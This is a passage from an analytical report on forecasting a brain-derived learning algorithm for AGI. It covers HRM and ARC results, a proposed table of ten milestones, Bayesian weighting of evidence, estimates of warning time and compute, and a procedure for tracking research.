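- **The two-speed design contributed little.** An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points, without any special tuning.
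- **Repeated refinement contributed a lot.** HRM feeds its draft back in and improves it several times. A single round of refinement added 13 points compared with none.
- **Most of the learning was specific to the test puzzles.** When the analysts trained HRM only on the example pairs from the 400 evaluation puzzles, its score on those puzzles fell from 41% to 31%. The other training puzzles had therefore added only about ten points.
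- **Altered copies of the training puzzles were essential,** but about 300 per puzzle worked as well as 1,000.

The brain-inspired part of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), its two-network hierarchy, was not responsible for its success. In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's laboratory in Montreal confirmed this with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which dropped the hierarchy, kept the iterative refinement, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters.

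Refinement itself is useful. Salvatori and Forasassi added it to their looped predictive coding network and tested the network on hard Sudoku puzzles. The version with refinement had 105,000 parameters and solved 85.7% of the puzzles in one attempt, while a version ten times larger without refinement solved 68.2%. The smaller network solved 99.3% when it also tried each puzzle with its digits relabelled in 1,024 ways and kept its most confident answer.

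The writer who had predicted a rapid rise became less confident after ARC Prize's analysis and the release of GPT-5, and the predicted model had not appeared by February 2026. The alarm lasted only about two months because Sapient had released its code and ARC Prize had unseen puzzles ready. If a company had kept a similar model secret, outsiders could have remained uncertain for much longer.

### Conventional models by late 2026

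Conventional models have since overtaken HRM on the ARC-AGI tests. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. Its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra also scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a player works out an unfamiliar game by trial and error, and 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Leading models had scored under 1% when ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026.

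These models can therefore learn some new tasks from very little experience, which many people had considered a distinctive strength of brains. But they first need an enormous amount of training data, and that amount has been growing. Alibaba trained Qwen3 in 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as were used for Llama 3.1. People's quick learning also depends on years of earlier experience, but that experience includes far fewer words. Models have improved less at retaining what they learn, since what they work out during a game still doesn't normally change their weights. The case for brain-inspired methods now depends more on whether they can learn from less total data and retain what they learn than on whether they can solve new puzzles.

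### Who is paying for the work

Much of the money for this research comes from organisations that want cheaper hardware. Rain AI, a chip start-up, and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the ImageNet result by Kerjan and colleagues. Equilibrium propagation appeals to these funders because an analogue circuit could settle into its answer using much less energy than a digital chip, though Kerjan's team says it is unclear whether predictive coding networks would suit such hardware. Salvatori and Forasassi, who work at the start-up Relational Intelligence and at Vienna University of Technology, also see physical circuits as the main practical use of their loops. A company could succeed in building this hardware without bringing AGI any closer, except by making computation cheaper.

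Others are aiming directly at intelligence. The Astera Institute, a non-profit founded by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, employs O'Reilly, whose group has published the theory and the Axon software. The Thousand Brains Project, which the Gates Foundation has supported, publishes Monty's code. Sapient and Pathway are private companies that have released papers and code. Google has far more computing power than any of these groups and could use it to scale up a design like Hope.

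Outside groups have checked the published claims for some brain-inspired methods much more than for others. ARC Prize tested HRM on unseen puzzles and examined which of its components affected its performance. The results for Monty, Hope, the Dragon Hatchling and the predictive coding networks come from the teams that built them, and no score that anyone could check has yet been published for Axon.

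## Which milestones would show that the algorithm is near?

Neuroscience has no test like ARC Prize's unseen puzzles for checking a claim to have found the cortex's learning algorithm. Anyone who wants to recognise a real discovery therefore has to decide beforehand which results would count and how much each should change their mind.

### Existing lists of milestones

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) set out a method for choosing milestones. The method first appeared in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020). They point out that surveys of experts give dates but don't show why the experts disagree or what would change their minds. Projects that measure AI progress track many things without identifying which matter most.

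In Cremer and Whittlestone's method, experts list the milestones between the present and the event they are worried about. They then draw an arrow from milestone A to milestone B if progress on A would allow progress on B. Finally, they pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows and any bottleneck that blocks the way to an important later milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone call these canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

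Cremer and Whittlestone tried using the method to find early warning signs of AI that performs about as well as an average adult on economically relevant tasks. The milestones came from interviews with 25 experts, including neuroscientists, about what machine learning still could not do. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows between the milestones themselves, so they describe the resulting map as far from definitive. From it they identified three candidate canaries: abstract representations that keep the different features of an input separate, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that are not visible, such as a person's intentions.

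Progress since then shows a weakness in the first of these milestones, which can serve as a warning only if people can agree on whether it has been reached. Cremer and Whittlestone expected such representations to underlie grammar and mathematical reasoning. Language models now write grammatically and prove famous conjectures, but nobody can say when a machine first had the right representations, because the milestone describes a system's internals rather than its behavior.

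Roadmaps for whole brain emulation are more concrete. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists fifteen milestones, from a complete simulation of one cell to a human emulation that can interact with people. The only one that mentions learning is an emulation of an invertebrate, such as a snail or an insect, that can learn. Researchers could train the animal before scanning it, then check whether the emulation still gave the trained responses.

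That check would show only that the scan had captured learned content. Sandberg and Bostrom explain, under the heading "Little need for whole-system understanding", that the builders of an emulation need to know the rules by which each part of the brain changes, but not why those rules work. A team could therefore pass every milestone on Sandberg and Bostrom's list and still be unable to write the algorithm down, although it would have a working copy to experiment on.

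Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, pay more attention to learning. One of their scales for rating brain models runs from synapses that never change to connections that grow and disappear. Another covers how long a model can keep learning, from seconds to years. They say the field still lacks standard criteria for judging an emulation. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, adds that no existing model has all the components an emulation would need, which include plasticity.

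No agreed list of milestones seems to exist for cortical learning. O'Reilly's three criteria come closest, but they are meant for judging whether a theory is complete, and O'Reilly has a theory of his own to defend. The ten milestones below are therefore a proposal, and other people might reasonably define them differently. Cremer and Whittlestone would recommend that a panel of experts debate them, but none has done so.

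### Ten proposed milestones

| Milestone | Pass condition | Status in late 2026 | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Connectomics** | | | |
| Map after learning | A team measures activity, wiring and synapse strength in the same piece of cortex after an animal has learned a task, and compares it with untrained animals | Partly met: activity and wiring from a mouse that watched videos | A much larger map with no record of what the animal learned |
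| Strength from images | A team predicts the strengths of individual cortical synapses from images, and electrical recordings confirm them | Not met: the number of synapses is only a rough guide | A method that reveals cell types or active genes but not strengths |
| Circuit that separates theories | A map of several connected areas, including the thalamus, shows whether a circuit that only one theory needs is there | Not met: the largest detailed mouse map covers about 1 mm³ | A wiring pattern that all the main theories predict |
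| **Neuroscience** | | | |
| Rule in a learning animal | A team measures a plasticity rule in the neocortex while an animal learns, and a laboratory that favours a rival theory gets the same result | Partly met: several rules have some support, but no rival has confirmed one | A clear result from brain slices or the hippocampus |
| Errors reach the right synapses | A team follows error signals from one cortical area to another, shows that they change the right synapses, and stops the learning by blocking only those signals | Partly met: mouse dendrites carry neuron-specific signals, with unknown source and unknown effect on synapses | A reward signal that is the same for every neuron |
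| Prediction for a new task | A rule published in advance predicts which synapses will change when an animal learns a new task, and does better than rival rules | Not met | A rule that its authors fitted to the data afterwards |
| Credit over minutes | A team shows how the cortex links an outcome to activity minutes earlier, and can prevent it from doing so | Not met: the best-supported mechanisms span seconds | A chemical trace that lasts for minutes but has no effect on learning |
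| **Machine learning** | | | |
| More from the same data | A brain-derived algorithm beats well-tuned backpropagation on language or another broad task, using the same data, and keeps its lead at larger sizes | Not met: near-parity in small networks | A win on small or artificial tests, or one that another part of the system explains |
| Continual learning | A brain-derived system picks up new skills for months and keeps its old ones, without retraining on an archive of past data | Not met: Monty retains objects but has not learned broader skills | A fixed model that looks things up in its own notes |
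| One algorithm for several senses | The same code learns vision, hearing and touch when its makers change only the inputs | Not met: predictive coding has learned photographs and text, but in different networks | A transformer with a brain-inspired part |

The connectomics milestones concern what a map contains rather than its size. The MICrONS project has come closest to mapping cortex after learning. Andreas Tolias, who co-led it, told Princeton University (2025) that its data were unique in combining structure and function in one experiment. But the mouse only watched short video clips. It had no task to learn, and there were no untrained mice for comparison, so nobody can tell which of the half billion connections had recently changed, or why.

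Matching neurons' activity to their wiring is also difficult. Schons reports that researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google needed hundreds of attempts and more than $10 million to record 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scan the same animal. The data cover most of the fish's brain, but fish have no neocortex.

A result can look like it meets a milestone without measuring the right things. 人民网's *全球首次！我国科学家实现单神经元三模态完整解析* (2026), a report on the website of China's *People's Daily*, describes how Chinese scientists determined gene expression, shape and function together in single neurons, which had previously required separate measurements. This is a useful advance, but it is not the combination in the table, because a neuron's genes and shape do not reveal how strong its synapses are. Synaptic strength is the hardest measurement and still has to be made.

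The neuroscience milestones require a rival laboratory to confirm the rule because a theory's supporters choose the experiments, decide which recordings to leave out and know which answer they want. A laboratory that expects a different result will look harder for mistakes. Sandberg and Bostrom's milestone of "ground truth models" would also help. In these cases, researchers already know the answer, so they can check whether a method recovers it. A team that infers a learning rule from cortical recordings could first run its analysis on a simulated network whose rule someone else had chosen and kept secret.

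The machine learning milestones are strong evidence only if one system meets them together. Transformers trained with backpropagation already handle text, images and sound with nearly the same code, so a brain-derived system that did only this would just match existing systems. A system that also learned from far less data and kept learning would have most of the abilities that make the cortex worth copying.

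By Cremer and Whittlestone's test, the best canary on this list is the discovery of how errors reach the right synapses, because it would lead to progress on the most other milestones. Theorists could discard several rival theories, anatomists would know which connections to look for, and engineers would learn how the cortex coordinates many layers. However, it is not a bottleneck, because a company could pass all three machine learning milestones by trial and error before neuroscientists had passed any of theirs. A period with few neuroscience discoveries therefore does not rule out a brain-derived algorithm.

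Cremer and Whittlestone also warn that a map of milestones may speed up the research it describes. They think this danger has to be weighed against the benefits of preparing early, but they don't consider it a reason to abandon the approach. For most of this list the risk seems small, since AI companies already know that their systems should learn more from less data. The risk is greater for the neuroscience milestones, because a funder might use them to choose experiments.

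### Weighing a result with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change an estimate. Suppose "near" means that within ten years somebody will write a program that learns as the cortex does, and that an observer initially gives this a 10% chance. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely worlds that fit everything the observer knows, and the algorithm is near in 100 of them. A result that would turn up in 60% of the worlds where the algorithm is near, but in only 10% of the others, would turn up in 60 of those 100 worlds and 90 of the other 900. An observer who sees the result must be in one of these 150 worlds, so the chance that the algorithm is near is 60 out of 150, or 40%.

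In general, if $p$ is the starting estimate and $k$ is how many times likelier the result is when the algorithm is near,

$$P(\text{near}\mid\text{result}) = \frac{k\,p}{k\,p + (1-p)}$$

| Result | Chance if near | Chance if not near | Ratio $k$ | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule correctly predicts which synapses change in a new task | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |
| A slice experiment agrees with one theory | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
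| A whole mouse connectome | 55% | 50% | 1.1 | 11% |

All three results are about equally likely if the algorithm is near, but they differ in how likely they are if it is not. For decades, laboratories have published slice experiments that agree with one theory or another, and they would continue to do so even if the algorithm were a century away.

The calculation also assumes that the result is correct. Suppose that whenever the milestone has not been reached, there is a 20% chance that somebody mistakenly announces that it has. An announcement would then come in 68 of the 100 worlds where the algorithm is near and in 252 of the other 900, so it should raise the estimate from 10% to only 21%. If a rival laboratory then confirmed the result and ruled out a mistake, the estimate should rise to 40%.

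If the result in the first row has not appeared by the time the observer expected it, the estimate should fall from 10% to about 5%. But companies can keep results secret. If half of all such results stayed secret, the estimate should fall only to about 8%.

Cremer and Whittlestone would set a low threshold for canaries, because they think it better to devote too many resources to monitoring false alarms than to miss a real change. A low threshold makes sense for deciding which results deserve a closer look, since that may take only a few days of an expert's time. It would be a bad policy for public warnings, because after several false ones people would have good reason to ignore the next.

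### Why a whole mouse connectome would be a weak signal

According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated in 2023 that a complete wiring diagram (connectome) of a mouse brain could take up to 17 years. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million, and correcting the software's mistakes by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Schons now sees a way to do it in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere the same essay gives the price of a first mouse connectome as the low hundreds of millions.

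Expansion microscopy accounts for part of the difference. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has also found a way to label each neuron with its own combination of colours, so that software can tell neighbours apart. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER reduces the need for human proofreading about 80-fold.

None of these advances depends on knowing how the cortex learns. If funding continues, the map will probably arrive at about the same time whether the algorithm is five years away or fifty. The US National Institutes of Health plans to have about a thirtieth of a mouse brain mapped by 2028 and the infrastructure to map a whole one by 2033. If the map came early, forecasters should become more optimistic about emulation but would have little reason to change their estimate of when the algorithm will be found.

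A mouse connectome would also lack activity recordings for most of its neurons. Microscopes can record about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons, roughly 20 times a second each. Schons's target is 200 measurements a second per neuron, or 14 billion a second for the whole brain, which is 700 times what researchers can manage now. Schons does not expect anyone to record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the near future.

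A whole-brain map would still be weak evidence, which is why its ratio in the example is 1.1 and not 1. The map would include the thalamus, so anatomists could look for the circuits that distinguish the theories. Discovering that one theory's circuit was missing would be a separate milestone and would need its own calculation. The elephantnose fish study is a precedent, which Januszewski and Jain call the first to show how a connectome can be combined with other information to study plasticity and learning.

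Size is just as poor a guide to the importance of a simulation. Schons reports that in 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. They had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, and gave each neuron between a fifth and a tenth of its real number of synapses. The simulation covered five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed, so it ran for about ten hours. It was a feat of computing, but it did not help explain the learning algorithm.

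### Why related milestones do not multiply

The ratios of two results can be multiplied only if the results are independent, meaning that once you know whether the algorithm is near, learning that one result has happened does not make the other any more or less likely. If two independent results each have a ratio of 6, their combined ratio is 36, which would raise the estimate from 10% to 80%.

Milestones in the same field are rarely independent. Suppose a laboratory measures a plasticity rule in a learning animal, then uses the same microscope, sensors and analysis to predict which synapses will change in a new task. With the first result in hand, the second might follow 90% of the time if the algorithm is near and 75% of the time if it is not. Its ratio is then only 1.2. For results $A$ and $B$, the combined ratio is

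$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{near})}{P(A\mid\text{not near})}\times\frac{P(B\mid A,\text{near})}{P(B\mid A,\text{not near})} = 6\times1.2 = 7.2$$

and the estimate rises to 44%. So the second success adds four percentage points to the 40% that the first one justified, where naive multiplication would have added forty. If the microscope had a fault that produced the first result, it probably produced the second as well.

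The same problem affects most of the table. Better microscopes would help with all three connectomics milestones. One new AI system could pass all three machine learning milestones on the day of its release, and a single error in how its makers ran the comparison could make all three passes false. Judging each new result by how surprising it is, given the earlier ones, corrects for this. A result from another laboratory, using a different method, is discounted less.

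Reaching one milestone can also make another stronger evidence. The ability to learn from several senses with the same code is weak evidence alone, since transformers have it. It would be much stronger evidence in a system that had already learned language from as few words as a child hears, because it would rule out that the system's makers had simply built in a lot of knowledge about language.

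### Testing O'Reilly's 2026 claim

O'Reilly's June 2026 paper, *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, meets none of the ten milestones, although its title claims the kind of discovery that the table is meant to detect.

The paper includes no new connectome. Its argument about the loop through the pulvinar relies on anatomy that specialists described years ago, so an observer should already have accounted for it. The new evidence is the experiment in slices of mouse hippocampus, and the table lists such a result as the likely false alarm for the milestone of a rule in a learning animal. O'Reilly also co-authored that experiment, and no rival laboratory has yet repeated it.

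O'Reilly has a detailed proposal for how errors reach the right synapses, but no recording of an error travelling between areas. O'Reilly uses behavioural timescale plasticity, which covers seconds, to explain how credit is assigned over longer periods, and suggests where its training signal might come from. A part of the thalamus that receives motor signals also sends fibres to the upper layer of much of the cortex, so signals about an animal's own actions could train the cortex's output neurons what to respond to. This idea is interesting and testable, but it would not explain learning over minutes.

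O'Reilly derived the rule three decades before the experiment that supported it, so the theory deserves some credit for prediction. But the milestone requires predicting which synapses will change in an animal learning a new task, and nobody has tried this with O'Reilly's rule.

The machine learning milestones are blank because the paper has no scores on standard tests. Even if O'Reilly is right, a rule that approximates backpropagation is unlikely to beat it on equal data. If a brain-derived algorithm did pass that milestone, the reason would probably be something other than the rule in the paper.

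In the illustrative example, this evidence belongs in the row for a slice experiment that agrees with one theory, so it would raise a 10% estimate to about 14%. It should raise confidence in the theory itself by more, since the experiment tested the theory fairly directly. The two estimates can differ because O'Reilly could be completely right about the rule while the rest of the algorithm remained unknown.

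The verdict is much more favourable under O'Reilly's three criteria because a theory can meet them by fitting what researchers already know. At the level of the algorithm, for instance, it has to be compatible "in principle" with known circuits. Several theories that contradict each other could meet that standard, and O'Reilly agrees that more experiments are needed to decide between them. The most informative next experiment would be for a laboratory that expects O'Reilly to be wrong to measure the same rising and falling activity at synapses in a mouse's neocortex as it learns.

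## How much notice would the milestones give?

Notice is the time between a milestone and the arrival of the AI system it warns of. For a brain-derived algorithm, estimates run from a few days to several decades. They differ mostly because people disagree about how long a new kind of AI would remain a laboratory curiosity and how quickly it would then overtake humans at nearly everything.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden arrival

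In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a small team could build superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, while the rest of the world carried on much as it does today. He expects this to take at most two years, and between 0 and 30 person-years of research, after a brain-like system first does something impressive that language models can't do. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a forecast built around language models, which puts the research at millions of person-years. He wouldn't rule out a single training run reaching both that first impressive result and superintelligence in the same week.

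Language models get close to human ability quickly by imitating human text. Byrnes argues that a brain-like system would have no such shortcut. It would start with nothing and work its way up, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks that any obstacle big enough to stop it above the human level would have stopped it earlier, before it could use language or do useful work. By the time it attracted attention, most of the hard research would be over. Its makers could then add neurons, speed it up, or run many copies that share what they learn.

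He also expects training to need about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022, or 2 × 10²² operations. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would finish this in 23 days. Tens of thousands of groups could afford this, and a government that watched only the large data centres would miss them.

On this account, the slow part of the research comes first, and much of it is public because researchers experiment with small models and publish their papers and code. Waiting for an impressive product gives two years' notice at most, while following the papers could give far more to someone who can tell which ones matter. Waiting becomes a worse strategy as language models improve, because most people won't look at a brain-like system until it does something language models can't, and that gets harder every month.

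### Would early versions work badly?

The most detailed reply in the comments came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt expects people to build a poor version of any new method before a good one, to combine it with language models, and to run it on huge clusters of chips well before anyone could run it on a gaming card. An early version might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts. If efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, removing that handicap takes

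$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln g}$$

years. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of an older forecast, better algorithms have made AI training about three times as efficient each year, which gives 6.3 years. Companies have also increased the computation they use by about 3.6 times a year. Counting both, the wait is 2.9 years. Byrnes doubts that these rates would carry over, because he attributes much of the improvement to language models' particular reliance on data and computing power.

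Another commenter argued that because evolution works in small steps, the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 parts and researchers have found 6, they should have something that partly works, and the other 14 could take a long time. Someone replied that copying is different from evolving. Engineers reached the modern steam engine through cruder engines that ran, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. This is a good objection, but AI researchers can add one brain-inspired part to a network that already works, as Google did with Hope, and see whether it helps.

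A commenter who had spent years in a lab that models the cortex hoped that brain-like systems would "learn badly before they learn well", giving their makers time to think about the danger. Byrnes replied that people have already been working out the algorithm for decades, and that his claim concerns only what follows the first impressive result. Both therefore expect a long period of poor performance. In June 2026, predictive coding came within two points of backpropagation on ImageNet in a small network, which may be an example of what outsiders would see during that period.

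Evidence from Go partly supports both sides. In 25 hours of one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt points out that a single run can make progress look misleadingly fast, and that Go and chess programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range. He estimates that going from a strong player to one far beyond any human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

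Other readers thought that language models would find the new method first, which would require them to match human researchers, and people would notice that. Byrnes expected them to remain research tools, much like a search engine. To show that an important idea can stay hidden for a long time, he also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which remained unproven despite a million-dollar prize. Seventeen months later, as Aaronson reported, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised version of it. In autumn 2026 language models also found faster algorithms for several classic computing problems, which is closer to inventing a learning method. These results make the readers' reply much stronger than when they made it. If those readers are right, the best warning may come from what language models can do in research.

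Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to the extreme case, in which a team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes its AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gave about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can do all AI research by itself. He held these views loosely. The replies make a gap of months or years look more likely than one of weeks, but a 10% chance of losing two years' notice is still large.

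### A lifetime of learning in 26 hours

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to connect the brain's computing power to a date for AI. Her 2020 report treats computation as a key bottleneck, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. One of her estimates, the lifetime anchor, starts from the fact that a person becomes a capable adult in about 30 years. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total is

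$$10^{15}\times 9.5\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds}\approx 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

Ten thousand chips that each manage 10¹⁵ operations per second do 10¹⁹ between them, so at full use they would finish in

$$\frac{9.5\times10^{23}}{10^{19}}\approx 95{,}000\ \text{seconds}\approx 26\ \text{hours}$$

The largest AI companies own many times that number of chips. *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* cites Cotra's 2019 price of about $10 million for 10²⁴ operations. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the price of 3 × 10²³ operations at about $200,000 in 2025. At that rate, the 10²⁴ operations in a whole lifetime would cost roughly $670,000.

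The figure for the brain is close to the median estimate in Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), which drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations to work out the effect of each spike gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and puts less than a 10% chance on needing more than 10²¹. The amount of computation needed for learning, as opposed to passing signals, is one of the larger uncertainties.

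| Brain's rate (operations per second) | Operations in 30 years | Time on 10,000 chips at full use |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 16 minutes |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 26 hours |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 110 days |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 3,000 years |

In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes calls 10¹⁴ "a very conservative upper bound" and notes that one high-end gaming card nearly reaches it. A reader objected that only a few synapses are active at any moment, and that ordinary chips run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way from brains. Memory is also a problem, because storing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses takes 100 terabytes. The card has 24 gigabytes, so storage alone would need more than 4,000 cards. An efficient algorithm might not need a number for every synapse, but relying on a single card still looks optimistic. The cluster of ten thousand H100s has enough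 memory, about 800 terabytes.

### Why the work would take longer than 26 hours

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. She also multiplied it by about 1,000, since machines tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts, which turns 26 hours into three years. She doubted the anchor partly because 10²⁴ operations were already affordable in 2020, so if they were enough, some company should have built the system. Byrnes answers that no company could run an algorithm nobody had discovered. He would also set the multiplier below 1, because a programmer can often replace a whole circuit of neurons with a line of code.

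Byrnes's answer about affordability is correct, but it limits what we can infer from the 26 hours. That figure is the time for one successful run of a finished algorithm, and most of the work is in finishing the algorithm.

Byrnes expects one or two full-length runs, along with many small experiments, to be enough, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once. But OpenAI had already trained two smaller GPTs and measured how performance improved with size. Nobody has such measurements for a cortical algorithm, and small tests can mislead, as they did for Forward-Forward. A hundred full-length runs would occupy the 10,000 chips for 110 days, not counting the time people would need to diagnose each failure. If the first success only matched a skilled person, Greenblatt's factor of 30 to 300 would add one to eleven months before the system was far more capable than any person.

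The system also needs experience to learn from, and to fit 30 years of it into 26 hours, it has to take it in 10,000 times faster than a person does. Recorded video and simulations can run at that speed, but a robot arm or a human teacher can't. Engineers could instead run 10,000 copies for about a day each and pool what they learned, but many lessons depend on earlier ones, so a copy with only a day of experience would not be ready to learn algebra. If the system needed 20,000 hours of practice with real objects, one after another, training would take at least 2.3 years however many chips it had. Byrnes thinks it is unlikely to need that much and expects videos, books and virtual worlds to supply nearly all of its experience.

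Chips must also exchange signals, which can be slower than the arithmetic. Byrnes cites a 2015 comparison in which the best supercomputers could not quite pass signals fast enough to simulate a brain in real time. Even in real time, simulating a 30-year childhood would take 30 years. But most of the brain's connections are short, so if neighbouring neurons shared a chip, only about a thousandth of the signals would have to travel between chips, by Byrnes's rough calculation.

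In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes guesses that it would take three to six years of engineering to turn a graduate student's rough code into a polished system that runs at scale. *Foom & Doom 1* keeps the gap to two years by assuming that most of that work happens while the method still looks unimportant. This is possible, since some researchers already tune brain-like models for ordinary chips, but neural networks developed differently. Google released its software library TensorFlow in 2015 and announced its own AI chips in 2016, after AlexNet had shown in 2012 that the investment was worthwhile.

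### Two earlier delays

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986, and AlexNet came 26 years later. For much of that time, a lack of data and fast chips held the algorithm back. ImageNet did not exist until 2009, and AlexNet was trained on it in less than a week with two gaming graphics cards. The delay for a brain-derived algorithm would probably be much shorter, because the chips and data already exist.

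Specialists had plenty of warning before AlexNet. By 1989 Yann LeCun's networks were reading handwritten digits, and in the 1990s banks used them to read cheques. In 2011 a neural network beat human volunteers at recognising German traffic signs. But most machine learning researchers had turned to other methods by then, and AlexNet's margin of victory surprised them.

The evidence was also public during the five years between the transformer (2017) and ChatGPT (2022). OpenAI described GPT-2 in February 2019, published curves in January 2020 showing that larger models made steadily better predictions, and followed them with GPT-3 a few months later. Anyone who took the curves seriously could have expected something like ChatGPT. Most people, including most governments, first paid attention when they could use ChatGPT themselves.

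In both cases, the people who understood the evidence had years of notice and everyone else had almost none. Understanding the evidence looks easier in hindsight than it was, because we now know which methods succeeded. An observer in 1990 would have had to choose backpropagation from many competing ideas, most of which never led to anything comparable.

Putting the history together with Byrnes's argument gives very different amounts of notice for different milestones. The ranges here are rough judgements:

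| Result | Possible notice | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists show how errors reach the right synapses | none to more than 25 years | Engineers might succeed without this knowledge, or have it and still lack the rest of the algorithm |
| A brain-derived algorithm clearly beats backpropagation on the same data in small language models | 1 to 7 years | AlexNet to GPT-2 took seven years, but the chips, software and money are now in place |
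| One system passes all three machine learning milestones | none to 2 years | It would already do things that language models can't, which is where Byrnes starts the clock |

The middle row is the most useful for planning because its result would come early enough to leave some time, and another laboratory could check it within weeks if the team released its code.

### If a company stops publishing

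All these figures hold only if people hear about the result when it happens. If a milestone comes two years before the system and the company announces it after 18 months, everyone else gets six months of notice.

Delays like this are normal. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for about seven months only the company, its partners and its testers knew what it could do. OpenAI's report on the release left out the model's size, its architecture and the computation used to train it. Similarly, outsiders first learned how capable this year's mathematical models were when the companies announced finished proofs.

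A brain-derived system might be easier to hide. Byrnes's upper figure of 30 person-years is equivalent to ten people working for three years, and a team of ten can keep a secret more easily than a team of a thousand. A large AI company could train the system on chips it already owned, without an unusual purchase or new building that outsiders could notice.

People who worry about AI may also keep quiet. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* chose not to ask Byrnes why he expects the cortical algorithm to be so efficient, because a good answer might help somebody build it. Byrnes sees no good option, because if word gets out about how the system works, many groups will rush to copy it, and if it doesn't, outsiders can't evaluate the risks or prepare for them.

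A halt in publishing can also be a warning sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. He could infer this because he knew who ought to have been publishing. The large AI companies already keep much of their research private, so a lack of papers from them on cortical learning is very weak evidence of hidden progress. It would be stronger evidence if a small group that had released its code for years suddenly stopped, though the most likely explanation would still be that its funding had run out or a company had hired its members.

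Small companies often need investors, which gives them a reason to announce early results. Sapient, for example, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model when the model could still only solve puzzles. A company with plenty of money and chips has less need to announce an early success and could scale it up fastest.

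## How could progress be tracked, and how much could AI do?

AI systems could help people track research on cortical learning and could also do some of that research. Better tracking would give people more notice of AGI, but faster research would shorten the time between a milestone and AGI.

### A procedure for tracking

The procedure proposed here combines fixed questions, AI systems that read new papers, experts who review the systems' findings, replication attempts, and forecasts.

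Each milestone first needs a yes-or-no question that a stranger could answer on a given date. The wording can fail to provide this, as in the 2025 forecast that a model inspired by research like the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) would match GPT-4 with at most a tenth of its parameters. GPT-4 was rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters, and ordinary open models with about 70 billion were already roughly as good, so a small model that matched it would not have been a sign of anything new. The outcome therefore depended on whether the research had "inspired" the model, and nobody had said how to decide that.

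A better question for the milestone of learning more from the same data might be whether, by the end of 2028, a brain-derived algorithm will predict text better than well-tuned backpropagation when both train on the same 100 million words. The algorithm would have to do better at each of three model sizes, the largest with at least 1 billion parameters, in a test run by people who did not develop it. A panel named in advance would decide whether the algorithm counts as brain-derived. If the organisers later found a flaw in the wording, they would add a new question and leave the old one in place, so that nobody could change the criteria after seeing a result.

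AI systems would then read new papers, preprints and code releases. For a plasticity experiment, they would record the species, brain area and cell type, whether the animal was learning at the time, how many cells the team measured and which rival rules the result excludes. They would also copy the passage supporting each entry so that a person could check it quickly. A system that read only titles and abstracts would probably have passed O'Reilly's June paper.

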